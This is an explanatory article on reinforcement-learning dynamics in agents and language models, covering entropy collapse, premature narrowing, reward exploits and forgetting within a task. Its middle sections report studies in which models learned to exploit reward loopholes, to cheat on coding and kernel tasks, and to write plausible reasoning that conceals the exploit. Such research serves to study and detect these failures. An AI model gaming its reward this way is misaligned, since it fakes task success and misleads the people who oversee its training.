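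The researchers also measured the effect in language models, using problems with several solutions that a program can tell apart. Before training, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way. Related work calls this kind of loss strategy collapse, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that it eventually lowers accuracy too.

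More sampling barely increased the variety of solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured how often two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions. The rate was 0.4% after a standard run, 1.3% after training 50% longer, and 0.8% with groups of 24 rollouts instead of 16. This is unsurprising because, according to the missing-sample formula, a solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 2.4% of groups of 24.

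### From rare actions to unreachable states

In a long task, small changes in the probability of choosing correctly at each step compound. If a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ends the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 0.6%, and at 90% about one attempt in 38,000. A drop from 99% to 95% would be hard to notice in any one state, yet the agent finishes about 60 times less often. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that none reaches the end rises from 3% to 95%.

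The damage is greater later in the task. If the agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, about 8% of attempts get past step 50, so it keeps practising the first half of the task but gets less and less data about the second half. The damage is smaller in tasks where the agent can correct its mistakes, because a wrong step delays it without ending the attempt.

With more than one state, the gradient picks up another factor:

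$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

where d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s per rollout and A(s,a) is the advantage of action a there. (This is the form for a task without discounting.) An agent that seldom enters a room therefore learns slowly what to do in it, however much a good choice there would pay.

In the building from the first section, a pantry gives a reward of 1, and a workshop behind one of four corridor doors gives 3. An agent that starts by choosing at random and follows the exact gradient learns to go right, into the corridor. With a learning rate of 0.1, its chance of going right falls from 50% to about 48% over the first ten updates, because the corridor's expected reward is still lower than the pantry's. By then the agent has learned enough about the doors to raise the corridor's expected reward above 1, and its chance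 of going right starts to climb.

If the corridor has 100 doors but still only one workshop, it is worth only 0.03 at the start, and the agent turns away from it much faster than it learns which door to open. By the time the corridor is worth as much as the pantry, the chance of going right has fallen to about one in 10²⁶. In theory this agent still converges to the best policy, because the gradient never quite reaches zero, but in practice it would never enter the corridor again.

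Mei and colleagues note that the constant c can be exponentially small in the number of states. The many-state version of the theorem in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* avoids this case by assuming that every state can be a starting state. If some attempts began in the corridor, the agent would keep learning about the doors whatever it did in the hall.

### What drives entropy down

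Researchers usually track narrowing with a single number, policy entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

A policy that spreads its probability evenly over four actions has an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. One that gives 97% to a single action and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.17.

A short calculation gives the direction in which an update moves it. If the logits change by small amounts Δθ(a), each probability changes by π(a) times the difference between Δθ(a) and the average change under the policy. Substituting this into the entropy gives

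$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta\theta(a)\right)$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to training in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Under natural policy gradient, Δθ(a) is η times the advantage, so entropy falls when probable actions tend to have high advantages. Under the plain gradient, the same rule holds with π(a) times the advantage in place of the advantage.

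A policy that picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If only the common action earns a reward of 1, the covariance between an action's log-probability and its reward is +0.20, and a natural gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02. Rewarding only the rare action instead makes the covariance −0.20 and raises entropy by about as much.

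Training on problems that a language model can already partly solve resembles the first case, because the model's likely answers are more often right. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B and found that it stayed positive throughout and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. A few tokens accounted for much of it. At the first step, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 in the top 0.02%.

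Entropy can therefore rise before it falls. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved for a simplified model that this happens exactly when the better strategies start with too little probability. An agent that initially chooses a good strategy 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time must pass through an even split, where entropy peaks at 0.69, before it settles on the good one.

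Some changes in entropy come from the training software. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can move at once. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) found another cause in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. Many systems leave out the least likely tokens when they generate rollouts, but compute the update as if they hadn't. Under that assumption, adding a constant to every advantage should make no difference on average, but in a two-billion-parameter model it changed how fast entropy rose or fell. With exact sampling, they detected no such effect.

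### The law linking reward to entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 language models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty, which are common ways of holding entropy up. Entropy fell steeply at first and then crept towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The relation between the score R and the entropy H fitted a simple curve:

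$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. On this curve, lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the score by 1.07a, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 raises it by a further 0.65a. Once entropy reaches zero, the score can go no higher than b − a. The researchers fitted a and b for the Qwen2.5 models to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Switching between three training algorithms didn't noticeably change the curve.

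A good fit doesn't prove that the fall in entropy causes the rise in reward. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues' experiments also show that the ceiling can change. When they restrained the updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary training, and the average score of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. They say the law may not be universal, since other groups have seen different patterns with other models or with off-policy data.

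Other researchers have since tested and corrected the law. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the correlation between entropy and performance varies widely between tasks, and that on most benchmarks entropy is not a reliable stand-in for performance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' method of estimating changes in entropy wrongly treats different states as equivalent.

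Liu derived a more general form of the curve:

$$b - R \approx a\,e^{H/\kappa}$$

A larger κ here means that nearly optimal strategies are scarcer, and it is unrelated to the committal rate. Cui and colleagues' law is the special case κ = 1, in which losing one unit of entropy closes 63% of the remaining gap to b. With κ = 2 it closes only 39%, so assuming the wrong exponent would lead to the wrong prediction of the final score.

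Liu's formula holds only for a middle stretch of training. In the model behind it, a policy that has concentrated entirely on the best strategy earns b, so the formula must fail before entropy reaches zero, the point at which Cui and colleagues calculate their ceiling. Liu also measures entropy over whole strategies, whereas Cui and colleagues average it over tokens. A model that always solves a problem the same way but varies its wording has low strategy entropy and fairly high token entropy.

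### Telling healthy convergence from premature narrowing

An agent that has found the best behaviour should narrow what it tries, so low entropy alone is not a sign of trouble. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time has the same entropy, 0.33, as one that is right 10% of the time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which low entropy is a useful warning. Higher entropy goes with higher accuracy when there is one correct continuation, its probability is below one half, and the errors are concentrated on a few alternatives. The relation reverses once the model is usually right.

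The speed at which entropy falls is slightly more informative than the fall alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in training language models, describes a run in which entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy improved on questions that needed only one step. However, a slow fall can also leave the agent settled on the wrong behaviour.

Entropy is easier to interpret when successes and failures are looked at separately. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that overall entropy doesn't consistently rank models by how well they reason, partly because a model can be much less certain in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Successful training should produce low entropy on problems the model solves. Low entropy is more worrying on problems it keeps failing, because the model is repeating the same mistake and will rarely sample anything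 that could correct it. The paper also recommends checking answer length and whether the model still has several correct strategies. One of the paper's runs failed even though it used a method designed to keep entropy up.

Repeating the training with different random seeds tests for the kind of trap that Chung and colleagues found. In their two-armed bandit, the stuck runs ended up as certain as the successful ones and could be distinguished only by their rewards. If some seeds end with much lower rewards than others, those runs narrowed too early. Similar rewards across seeds are weaker evidence that the runs avoided the trap, because in the building with 100 doors practically every run would end in the pantry.

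A more direct test is to make the agent do what it has stopped doing and measure the reward. This works well for a single decision. A few dozen forced pulls would usually reveal the mistake of the bandit agent in the first section, which gave up the better arm too early. The test can mislead when there are several states, because the agent may not know how to act well in the state where the tester puts it. An agent placed in the four-door corridor before it has learned which door to open averages 0.75, which seems to confirm that the pantry was the right choice. To find out how much reward the agent could earn in the corridor, the tester has to start a copy of it there and let it train.

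## How a reward exploit displaces the intended behaviour

The agent that turned away from the corridor earned less reward than it could have. An agent that starts using an exploit often earns more reward than before, but can still lose the intended behaviour.

### An example with three behaviours

Suppose an agent can respond to a task in three ways. It can idle, which earns no reward. It can do the job as the designer intended, which earns 0.8 on average because one attempt in five fails. Or it can use an exploit, which earns 1 every time. At the start of training, the agent idles 49% of the time, attempts the job 50% and uses the exploit 1%.

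With exact natural policy gradient, each update raises every behaviour's logit by the learning rate times its reward. The probabilities after some training are therefore

$$\pi_t(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{t\,r(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{t\,r(b)}}$$

where t is the learning rate times the number of updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, t = 5 corresponds to 50 updates.

| t | Idle | Intended | Exploit | Average reward |
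|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 93.3% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 87.1% | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| 20 | about 0 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0.90 |
| 30 | about 0 | 11.0% | 89.0% | 0.98 |
| 40 | about 0 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 1.00 |
| 60 | about 0 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 1.00 |

The intended behaviour peaks at about 93% and then declines. The reason is visible in the rate at which a behaviour's probability changes under this rule:

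$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\left(r(a) - J\right)$$

where J is the agent's current average reward. A behaviour gains probability for as long as it earns more than J. At the start J is 0.41, so honest attempts do well by comparison. As the agent stops idling, J climbs towards 0.8, and at about t = 5.3 the few exploiting attempts push it past that. From then on honest attempts earn less than average, although they succeed as often as they ever did.

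The exploit gains on the intended behaviour from the first update. The ratio of exploit to intended behaviour starts at 1 to 50 and doubles every 3.5 units of t, so the two are equal at t = ln 50 / 0.2 ≈ 19.6. The exploit's gain is easy to miss at t = 5 because both behaviours have grown as idling has declined.

The average reward doesn't show that the agent is losing the intended behaviour. It rises from start to finish because its growth rate equals the variance of the reward between behaviours, which can't be negative. Meanwhile, the share of attempts that do the job successfully falls from 75% at its peak to 1.3% at t = 40.

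How fast the exploit takes over depends on how hard the task is. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the exploit's advantage is only 0.05, and it doesn't become as common as the intended behaviour until t = 78. If they succeed only 20% of the time, this happens at t = 4.9, and the intended behaviour never gets above 57%. An agent that trains on a mixture of problems should therefore start using the exploit on the hard ones first, if it works equally well on all of them. Consistent with this, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that including easier problems in training can reduce exploiting.

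With the plain softmax gradient, the exploit takes over more abruptly, because the gradient scales each change by the behaviour's probability. Suppose the agent has stopped idling and uses the exploit 1% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 2,400 updates for the exploit to reach 10%, but only about 660 more to reach 90%. A designer checking after 2,000 updates would see the agent working almost entirely as intended.

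Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt described similar sudden changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), where they gave flawed rewards to agents of varying capability. In some environments, agents above a certain level of capability behaved in a qualitatively different way, and their performance on the designer's real objective dropped sharply. The study mostly compared different agents, though, while the example here follows one agent through training.

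### Why fixing the reward may not be enough

Suppose the designer notices the exploit at t = 60 and changes the reward for it to zero. The intended behaviour now earns more than anything else the agent can do. But only about one attempt in 3,300 still uses the intended behaviour, so by the missing-sample formula about 98% of batches of 64 attempts contain no examples of it.

If a batch contains only exploits, all its GRPO scores are zero and the agent learns nothing from it. On average, the agent goes through about 51 batches before it makes an honest attempt, and about 64 before an honest attempt succeeds.

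If the batch is treated as one group, the successful attempt gets a score of about +7.9. But if the program averages the update over all 64 attempts and uses a learning rate of 0.1, even that success raises the probability of the intended behaviour only from 0.0307% to 0.0315%.

Punishing the exploit would not help under GRPO, because a batch in which every attempt earns −1 also produces scores of zero. A method with a fixed baseline of zero does get a signal from the −1, but the softmax update multiplies the correction by one minus the probability of the sampled action, a factor of about 0.0003 here. Each sampled exploit therefore lowers its own logit by only 0.00003 at the same learning rate.

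The delay comes from the sampling. Exact natural gradient doesn't have to wait for an honest attempt, and it would bring the intended behaviour back to 50% in about 10 units of t, or 100 updates. (The exact plain gradient would need about 20,000.)

It therefore matters how soon the designer notices the exploit. At t = 40, only about a third of batches lack an honest attempt, so the agent would see one almost at once. At t = 80, it would wait about 2,800 batches for one. Every 20 units of further training on the exploit multiply the wait by about 55, while the average reward barely changes.

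A language model has better prospects than this agent in one respect, because it trains on many tasks with the same weights, and some of those tasks may never have contained the loophole. Honest attempts still earn reward on those tasks, and what the model learns from them may carry over to the others. The card-playing agent described earlier also slowly returned to a card it had abandoned. A designer who saved a copy from before the exploit took over could also restore it.

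### When honest attempts earn nothing

The agent in the example could already do the job 80% of the time. Training starts to favour an exploit much more easily when honest attempts almost always fail.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, encountered this when they trained language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel that gave wrong results scored zero. A correct one scored

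$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where the fraction is how many times faster the kernel ran than a reference program. In early experiments with a model of seven billion parameters, the researchers saw frequent exploits, and the model failed to learn the task.

The researchers' explanation is that a model that can't write a correct kernel probably earns reward only from its exploits, which GRPO then amplifies. They sampled 16 answers per task. If 15 score zero and one exploit earns any positive reward, the exploit's relative score is +3.87. An exploit that earns 0.4 gets the same relative score as one that earns 1.3, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in this case is proportional to the exploit's reward.

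Honest successes in the same group would weaken that push. If eight honest kernels each earn as much as the exploit, the exploit's score drops to +0.88. If each earns twice as much, the group average rises slightly above the exploit's reward, and training makes the exploit less likely.

Baronio and colleagues responded by switching to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. Given 16 series of attempts at each test task, it solved 56% of the tasks before training and 82% afterwards. This fits the explanation, although the two models differed in more than their ability to write kernels. The stronger model also exploited the reward on tasks that combine several operations until the researchers gave zero reward to any answer that failed stricter checks.

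The scoring also discouraged genuine attempts that nearly succeeded. In one version of the training, where the model got a single try at each kernel, many of its kernels needed only one small correction to work but still earned zero reward. When Baronio and colleagues tried partial rewards, for instance for kernels that merely compiled, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but didn't necessarily work.

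Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, trained a language model on several kinds of computer work, including adding features to existing software. In an initial screening of the feature-adding tasks, with eight attempts at each, about 83% of usable tasks had no successful attempt. In one early training run, exploits made up 12.3% of all attempts at feature-adding tasks but 42.8% of the attempts that earned reward.

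By these two figures, an exploiting attempt was about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as any other attempt. Seven in eight attempts contained no exploit, so a designer reading a random sample might have thought the problem minor. But the update reinforces rewarded attempts, and nearly half of those were exploits. Zhang and colleagues closed the loopholes they had identified.

### How exploits spread during training

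*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, that had to develop a working exploit, whereas the three-behaviour agent had one from the start. The models trained on medium and hard programming problems. From the first step, a large share of their answers attempted an exploit, but these attempts failed and earned no reward, so the models shifted to trying to solve the problems. That earned little reward too, so they returned to a different kind of exploit, which worked and dominated the rest of training.

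In the middle phase, the models stopped using an exploit that did not earn reward. Anyone who stopped watching at that point could have wrongly concluded that the models had given up cheating altogether.

The exploit seems to replace honest successes in some models and only failures in others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked both the reward used in training and true reward, which measures whether the model really solved the task. When the cheating began, true reward stopped improving in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

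The three-behaviour example predicts a fall in honest solutions. A plateau could mean that exploits mainly took over problems the model had been failing anyway. On a problem that the model solves reliably, an honest answer and an exploit both earn full reward, so the update does little to favour the exploit. A plateau is still harmful, because the model can earn reward on the remaining problems without learning to solve them.

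*Countdown-Code* also complicates the prediction that exploits replace intended solutions on the hardest problems first. On two sets of programming problems outside the training data, the trained models cheated less on the harder set. The researchers attribute this to cheating being more difficult there. Models may therefore cheat less on hard problems if the exploit is also hard to carry out.

A reward exploit can quickly displace the intended behaviour. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems that contained a deliberate loophole. Exploits spread gradually at first, but by about step 20 they accounted for more than 90% of answers. Accuracy on the training problems rose steeply, while accuracy on the test problems stagnated or fluctuated.

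The model often wrote plausible-looking reasoning even when it had used the loophole. To identify exploits, the researchers altered the loophole and checked whether the model still got the answer right. Without that check, or a separate set of test problems, the training curve would have looked like that of a model getting better at mathematics.

Something similar can happen without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play a series of games while keeping the earlier games in the prompt. Three of the five models used exploits in this set-up. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found an exploit, and then almost always used it again. Their weights never changed, so having the earlier games in the prompt was enough to sustain the behaviour.

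### Separating the pressures on a behaviour

A behaviour may become more common because reward favours it directly or because reward favours something that happens to go with it, and the increase alone does not show which. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for such questions. A trait is any property that some of a model's rollouts have and others lack. The framework quantifies how much different training pressures contribute to the change in a trait's frequency. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models.

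The three-behaviour example can show why the split is useful. Under its update rule, the frequency p of any trait changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,\left(R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where the two R's are the average rewards of attempts with and without the trait. (This is a simple hand calculation for the example and much less general than Apollo's framework.) For the exploit itself at t = 5, the frequency is 5.1% and the difference in reward about 0.21, so it gains roughly one percentage point per unit of t. At t = 20 the difference is slightly smaller, but the exploit gains five points, because p(1 − p) is largest when a trait appears in half of all attempts.

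Now suppose the agent adds a long explanation to 90% of its exploiting attempts and to 20% of the others. The explanations have no effect on reward, but they become more common, from 24% of attempts at t = 5 to 89% at t = 40, because they accompany the exploit. At t = 10, attempts with a long explanation earn about 0.08 more on average than those without.

A designer who saw only that figure might penalise long explanations, and the agent would then learn to use the exploit without them. To stop the exploit, the designer has to know that long explanations increased only because of it. Apollo Research give a similar reason for their work, arguing that developers who know which pressure makes an unwanted trait spread should be able to remove the cause.

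The formula above leaves out the spread of behaviour between tasks that share a network's weights. *SimHack* (2026) includes it in a method for forecasting exploits in programming tasks. For each training prompt, the method keeps a probability distribution over kinds of behaviour, like a row of the table above. It learns from a few reference training runs how sampled outcomes reinforce or suppress those behaviours and how the behaviours spread between tasks. It then simulates a new run before it is carried out.

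The researchers define the onset of exploiting as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts exploit, which is about t = 19.6 in the three-behaviour example. Their forecasts of the onset had a median error of 11.3%, or about 23 steps if the onset is at step 200. The forecasts also ranked training set-ups by onset fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and true orders. They were still reasonably accurate for model sizes, learning rates and numbers of rollouts that the reference runs hadn't covered.

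The description is simple, yet it predicts real training runs, which suggests that the process in the example is close to what happens in language models. But the method learns from past runs, so it presumably can't forecast an exploit that none of them contained.

### Does more exploration help or hurt?

In the bandit and building examples, too little exploration hurt the agent. When the reward is imperfect, more exploration isn't obviously better, because an agent that tries more things also finds more exploits.

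A training run with 400 steps of 256 rollouts makes 102,400 attempts. If the agent hits on an exploit once in a million attempts, the run has about a 10% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 64% if the rate is one in 100,000, and discovery is practically certain if it is one in 10,000. Anything that makes unusual behaviour ten times more common could therefore turn an exploit that most runs miss into one that most runs find.

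Alex Turner argued the opposite, that settling early can protect an agent, in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever led the agent to act as it did, which need not produce an agent that seeks reward itself. For example, a robot might get reward when somebody presses a button after it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its tendency to put rubbish in bins. The robot could earn more reward by pressing the button itself, but if it never tries this, training never reinforces it.

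The plain softmax gradient supports this argument to some extent. Suppose the three-behaviour agent performs the intended behaviour 70% of the time, idles 29% and exploits 1%. The gradient is 0.161 for the intended behaviour's logit and 0.0043 for the exploit's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the exploit's probability falls by about 0.6% of its value per update, even though it earns the highest reward, because the growth of the intended behaviour lowers that probability faster than the exploit's own logit raises it. With sampled rollouts, the exploit could then disappear from the data before its probability recovers.

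*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an online essay, argues, mainly on theoretical grounds, that developers should try to influence what a model explores as well as what it is rewarded for, because the reward function can only evaluate behaviours that the model tries. The essay applies this to "motivations", meaning internal features that shape a model's behaviour across many situations, with no claim about feelings.

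How much an exploit's initial rarity protects an agent depends heavily on the update rule. Under exact natural gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.01% instead of 1% becomes as common as the intended behaviour at t = 43 instead of 20, so a hundredfold reduction only roughly doubles the time. Under the plain gradient, the same reduction makes the takeover more than 90 times slower.

Researchers have started to study such starting conditions with toy models. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, including rich-get-richer dynamics, in which behaviours that start out common grow fastest. *Physics of RL* examines when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare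 and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be. When initial rarity and task diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary beyond which this reasoning dominates is close to a straight line.

This result may arise because a habit that works for a single task is reinforced only when that task comes up, whereas reasoning about reward can be reinforced on every task. If this holds for large models, the protection Turner describes would weaken as developers train on more kinds of tasks. That protection also does little when a model already has the idea of exploiting the reward before training begins, as the two models in *From Rebound to Remedy* evidently did.

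An agent that settles early on an exploit can miss intended behaviour that would earn more reward. Under the kernel scoring of Baronio and colleagues, a correct kernel that matches the speed of the reference program earns 1.3, and one that is twice as fast earns 2.3. A fast kernel that uses no exploit could therefore earn more than an exploit that only matched the reference. The small model would have earned more by switching from its exploits to such kernels, but it hardly ever produced a correct one.

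I think the disagreement about exploration arises mostly because different behaviours earn the most reward in different tasks. In the three-behaviour example, the exploit earns more than any honest attempt can, so an agent that explores thoroughly will end up using it, and the designer is better off if the agent never finds the exploit. In the kernel task, the best honest solution can earn more than the exploit, so exploration can lead the agent away from the exploit.

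In Go, the reward matches the aim because the program is rewarded for winning. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote David Silver of DeepMind on the training of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself for 40 days. The program first discovered the standard corner sequences that human players had developed over centuries. Later it dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professional players have since studied and adopted. A chart of how often it used one of the dropped sequences would rise and fall like the intended behaviour in the table, but here the replacement was better.

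Designers rarely know in advance whether more exploration will help or do harm, and it may do both in the same task. A model might first adopt a crude exploit, then find the intended solution, which gets more reward, and later find another exploit that gets still more. Adding exploration helps while the model is using the first exploit but does harm once it has found the intended solution, even though the average reward rises both times.

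## How skills decay in situations the agent no longer meets

When the agent in the building stopped going to the corridor with 100 doors, it learned nothing more about the doors but kept what it already knew. It had separate scores for each room, so an update in the hall did not change the corridor's scores. An agent whose policy is a neural network uses the same weights in every room, so an update in the hall can also change how it acts in the corridor.

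### Lookup tables and shared weights

A lookup table stores separate numbers for every situation. If an agent with a table learns which corridor door to open and then spends a million attempts in the pantry, it will still open the right door when it returns to the corridor. But the table holds nothing about situations the agent has never been in, so it is useless for most video games and for language, where few situations occur twice. A network can cope with a new situation because training on similar ones has shaped the weights it uses there. Training on other situations can also change those weights in ways that damage behaviour the agent has already learned.

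For a small update, the effect is easy to calculate. Let J(u) be the loss in situation u, the number that training tries to reduce. Training on u changes the weights by −η∇J(u), where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇J(u) lists how the loss responds to each weight. The loss in another situation v then changes by about

$$\Delta J(v) \approx -\eta\,\nabla J(u)\cdot\nabla J(v)$$

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) measures interference by this inner product. Training on u helps with v when the product is positive and does harm when it is negative. For example, if the gradients are (2, 1) for u and (−1, 1) for v, the product is −1, and an update on u at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss on u by 0.5 and raises the loss on v by 0.1. In a lookup table the product is always zero, because no two situations share a weight.

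Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, built a task small enough to work through by hand. An agent on a line of squares has to walk right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It sees one number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability

$$\pi(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wo+b)}}$$

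The policy has only two weights, w and b. The gradient of the score wo + b is (−c, 1) on the way out and (c, 1) on the way back, so the inner product of these gradients is 1 − c².

If c = 0.5, the inner product is 0.75 and the outbound gradient's inner product with itself is 1.25, so the homeward score rises by 0.6 whenever training raises the outbound score by 1. An agent that starts with weights of zero and trains only on walking home until it steps left 95% of the time will step right only 14% of the time on the way out. If it then trains only on the way out until it steps right 95% of the time there, its chance of stepping left on the way home falls to 53%, so it loses nearly all of the homeward skill without taking a homeward step.

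With c = 1 the inner product is zero, and the same training leaves the homeward skill unchanged. With c = 2 it is −3, and because the two trips call for opposite steps, training on the outward trip improves the homeward skill from 95% to 98%. Wołczyk and colleagues found the same dependence on c when they trained such agents. Smaller values of c made the agent rely on b, which acts identically on both trips, and it forgot more. It also forgot more when the apple was further away, because early in training it seldom got far enough to practise the way home.

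Developers can't simply remove interference, because generalisation depends on the same inner product. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that agents in large or randomly generated environments need some influence between states to do well. Bengio and colleagues found that, given enough data, value-learning agents with less interference tended to do worse in starting situations they hadn't trained on.

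### Catastrophic forgetting compared with forgetting inside one task

Researchers first described severe interference in networks that learned one thing after another. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) recounts the best-known experiment, which McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's accuracy on the old sums had dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and 0% by the fifteenth.

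People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but only gradually, so the abrupt loss in neural networks attracted attention. French attributes it to the single set of shared weights that also lets networks generalise.

The order of training affects how quickly an old skill returns. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8, as if they had never learned it. Other rats that learned both delays together, and later trained on one at a time, could switch back quickly.

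An agent learning a single task can also forget, but its circumstances differ from those of the network that learned sums.

| | The network learning sums | An agent learning one task |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the data | The experimenters | The agent, through its own policy |
| Boundaries between tasks | One, at a known moment | None marked |
| Is the old skill still needed? | Not for the new sums | Often, to reach later parts of the task or to earn reward there |

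Forgetting can speed itself up because the agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from. Suppose the agent in the four-door building has learned to pick the workshop 95% of the time, which makes the corridor worth 2.85. If interference from other training lowers this to 30%, the corridor is worth 0.9, less than the pantry. Updates in the hall then steer the agent left, so it gets even less of the corridor practice it needs to relearn to pick the workshop. McCloskey and Cohen could have mixed a few old sums into the new training at any time, but the agent has to walk to the corridor to practise there.

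Forgetting is hard to measure when there are no clear boundaries between tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define it in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* as the difference between a network's performance on each task just after learning it and its performance on that task at the end of training. Calculating this requires knowing when one task stopped and the next began. In a video game, an agent may shift gradually from mostly playing the first level to mostly playing the third, with no clear moment when the task changed.

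The network could still learn the sums with 2 after forgetting those with 1, but an agent that forgets how to cross the first room of a game can't get to the second. Its reward then falls, and its failures put the first room back into its data. If it forgets something about a room it no longer reaches, though, its reward doesn't change.

### The Memento experiment

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, tested whether interference within a single game was holding agents back. They began with *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player crosses a series of rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Their agent used Rainbow, an improved form of Q-learning, with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It quickly reached a score of 6,600 and stayed there for the rest of its 200 million frames.

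The researchers then copied the agent's network into a second agent, named Memento after the film about a man who can't form new memories. The second agent started every attempt where the first had got stuck and trained only on what came after. Because the two agents had separate weights, nothing the second one learned could disturb the first one's play in the early rooms. The second agent reliably got past the plateau and reached a maximum score of 14,500. An agent with random starting weights also got past it.

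Training the original agent for longer didn't raise its score above 6,600, and neither did doubling the size of its network. The agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond this plateau, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain it. The researchers conclude that the agent couldn't learn from this experience without getting worse at the rooms leading up to the plateau.

Fedus and colleagues repeated the test across the Atari collection, starting the new agent at the earliest point where the old one had reached its highest score in a sampled attempt. The new agent improved on the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Doubling the original agent's training time gave a median gain of only 3.3%. Doubling the size of its network gave a gain of 7.4% according to the paper's main text, but no gain according to the caption of an appendix chart. DQN, a simpler agent,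 had a median gain of 17% from the Memento treatment.

These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of interference, because some of the gain may come from extra practice beyond the plateau. A Memento agent spends all of its frames there, while an agent that trains for longer spends many of its extra frames replaying the early game. When the researchers used a variety of starting points instead of one, the median gain fell to 11.9%, though more games improved.

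A separate measurement supports the interference explanation more directly. The researchers divided games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and checked how its errors in predicting value changed in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. The same happened in many parts of *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. There, training on late segments increased errors in early ones more than training on early segments increased errors in late ones.

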